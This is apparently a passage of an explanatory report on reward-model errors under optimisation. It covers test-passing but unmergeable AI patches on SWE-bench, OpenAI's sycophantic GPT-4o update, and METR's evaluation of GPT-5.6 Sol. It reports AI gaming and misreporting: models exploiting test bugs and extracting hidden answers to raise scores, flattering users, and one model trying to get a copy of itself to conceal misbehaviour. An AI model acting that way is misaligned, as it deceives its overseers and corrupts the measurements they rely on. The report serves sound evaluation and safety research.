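Unless X is independent of V, the factor m(v) favours the true values at which large errors are most common.

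Suppose half of a model's answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). The only error in the scores is an extra 3 points for the 1% of bad answers that contain an apology. The share of good answers rises from 50% to 70% with β = 1, but is 60% with β = 1/2 and only 20% with β = 1/3. Since no error exceeds 3, the decline comes entirely from the error's dependence on V.

According to the paper, the relationship between the true and spurious parts of the reward may also change after training. If apologies accompanied good answers in the preference data, the reward model would look accurate on that data, but a policy could learn to apologise without giving a good answer.

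### Scores found by searching

Zhang and colleagues agree that the scores from open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to find text that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrated, the scores had a much heavier upper tail. Some high-scoring outputs in this kind of search are nonsense.

The moment generating function, M(t), is the average of exp(t · score) and measures the tail of the score distribution. For a standard normal distribution, M(t) = exp(t²/2). Faster growth means very high scores are more common. Under a KL penalty, M(t) grew faster than exp(t²/2). Rényi penalties reduced the excess, especially at order 4.

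These results are compatible with those of Kwa and colleagues, who sampled ordinary text and ran a different search on a different reward model. Together, the two sets of results show that one unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no extreme errors exist. The theorems concern the tail under π₀, but the scores here came from a policy trained to find errors, so they do not show that this tail is heavy. A mixture of ordinary text and a few exploits can have a heavier tail than either alone. An exponential distribution, which counts as light-tailed, also makes M(t) grow faster than a normal distribution does. The experiment also differed from ordinary training because the reward model scored the responses without their prompts.

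### Tests that pass unacceptable work

For programming tasks, developers can use automatic tests instead of a reward model. If a test only passes or fails each output, U is 1 or 0, so it can't have a heavy tail, but the test can still pass bad work.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measures how often project maintainers would reject AI-written code that passes automatic tests. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI agent proposes a change to the code, known as a patch or pull request (PR), which counts as correct if it passes the tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had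 passed the tests and 31 had failed.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing the models' approval rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than under the maintainers' adjusted judgements.

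Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others because of poor style. Whether a rejection for style counts as an error in U depends on whether V includes style. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgements seemed to widen with newer models, but this trend depends on which data METR included. The table gives standard errors in brackets.

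| Data | Average gap (percentage points) | Change in gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| All models, without the 68% adjustment | 34.9 (2.2) | +15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |
| All models, scikit-learn project | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| All models, Sphinx project | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |

METR calls this weak evidence of a widening gap. Even a real widening would not prove that the tests were becoming less reliable. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing patches, the unadjusted gap would be 20 points for a model that passed 40% of the tests and 40 points for one that passed 80%.

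However, the same test can be much less reliable on harder tasks. Suppose a test passes every correct solution and 5% of incorrect ones. If half of a model's attempts are correct, 95% of those that pass are correct. If only 1% of attempts are correct, this share falls to 17%, and if only one in 1,000 is correct, it falls to 2%. Best-of-n can't improve on these shares, because all passing attempts have the same score. A designer who checks a test only on easy tasks could therefore greatly overestimate its reliability on hard ones.

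Tests also make the opposite error of rejecting good work. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from open-source projects may reject a working solution because they were written to check one particular change. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but later audits found more.

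### Errors among the highest-scoring outputs

Reward errors matter most among the outputs that optimisation makes common. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, analysed this with a simple model in which V is an output's percentile under π₀, from 0 to 1. The proxy assigns the same percentiles but may put them in the wrong order, and its score depends only on V. Under exponential tilting, the average true value is

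E_π[V] = ∫₀¹ v(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β · (exp(1/β) − 1)),

where v(u) is the true percentile of an output with score u. The exponential gives the highest scores the most weight. The KL divergence depends only on β, so different errors can be compared at the same divergence. The table applies the formula to four proxies. Without optimisation, the average V is 0.5.

| KL (nats) | Correct order | Top 10% reversed | Top 50% reversed | Top 10% correct, rest reversed |
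|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The proxy that is right only about the top 10% does harm at first, but under strong optimisation it is nearly as good as a perfect one. Reversing the order of the top 10% does little harm here because even the worst of those outputs is better than the other 90%. The model is limited because it measures V by percentile, which treats a disastrous output as only slightly worse than a poor one. Real reward models also give different scores to outputs of equal value.

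Zhang, Wang and colleagues used this analysis to improve rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by comparing strong responses and adding criteria that distinguished them. On health questions, a model trained with rubrics written from the prompts alone beat a comparison model 21.7% of the time, while one trained with rubrics refined on four diverse pairs of strong responses beat it 34.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so its errors may have affected both the rubrics and the results. But the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria chosen by experts, also rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

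*CriticHack* (2026) found direct evidence of the problem in a reward model that scores robots' behaviour from images. The model's average error was low even though it made mistakes on the cases that optimisation made more common.

### User feedback in ChatGPT

A reward signal that is useful on its own can still do harm when a developer combines it with others. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

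OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong, but the signal could also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

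A change in weights alone can have this effect. Suppose flattery lowers the main signal by 2 points and raises user feedback by 1. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, flattery changes the total reward by 3w − 2. Training therefore discourages flattery when w is below two-thirds and encourages it when w is above two-thirds.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the failure. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it was probably biased towards agreeable answers, as the reward signal was. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

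The case suggests that error can depend on qualities that users like in the short term but that make an answer worse. It can't show whether the error had a heavy tail, because OpenAI published no distribution of scores. A moderate bias across many conversations could have produced the same behaviour. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, so the ratings may have been only part of the cause.

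### Cheating on long tasks

Error can also depend on what a model can do. METR (2026) found this when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR scores its software tasks automatically, and the model sometimes raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods. For example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer to a task.

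The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while cheating that METR missed would make the estimate too high. METR evaluated the model under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published report, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

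If V is 1 for an honest success and 0 otherwise, a successful cheat has U = 1, V = 0 and X = 1. This error never exceeds 1, so it can't have a heavy tail, but it changed the estimated time horizon by a factor of more than 20. The effect was so large partly because the errors affected several informative long tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for those tasks, so every attempt at them must have involved detected cheating. An error rate measured on short tasks would not have predicted this.

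GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Finding a bug in a test or extracting a hidden answer takes skill, so more capable models may be able to exploit errors that weaker models can't. But one model doesn't establish a trend, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

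A lower rate in future models would not necessarily mean that the error had shrunk. METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR already included the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.
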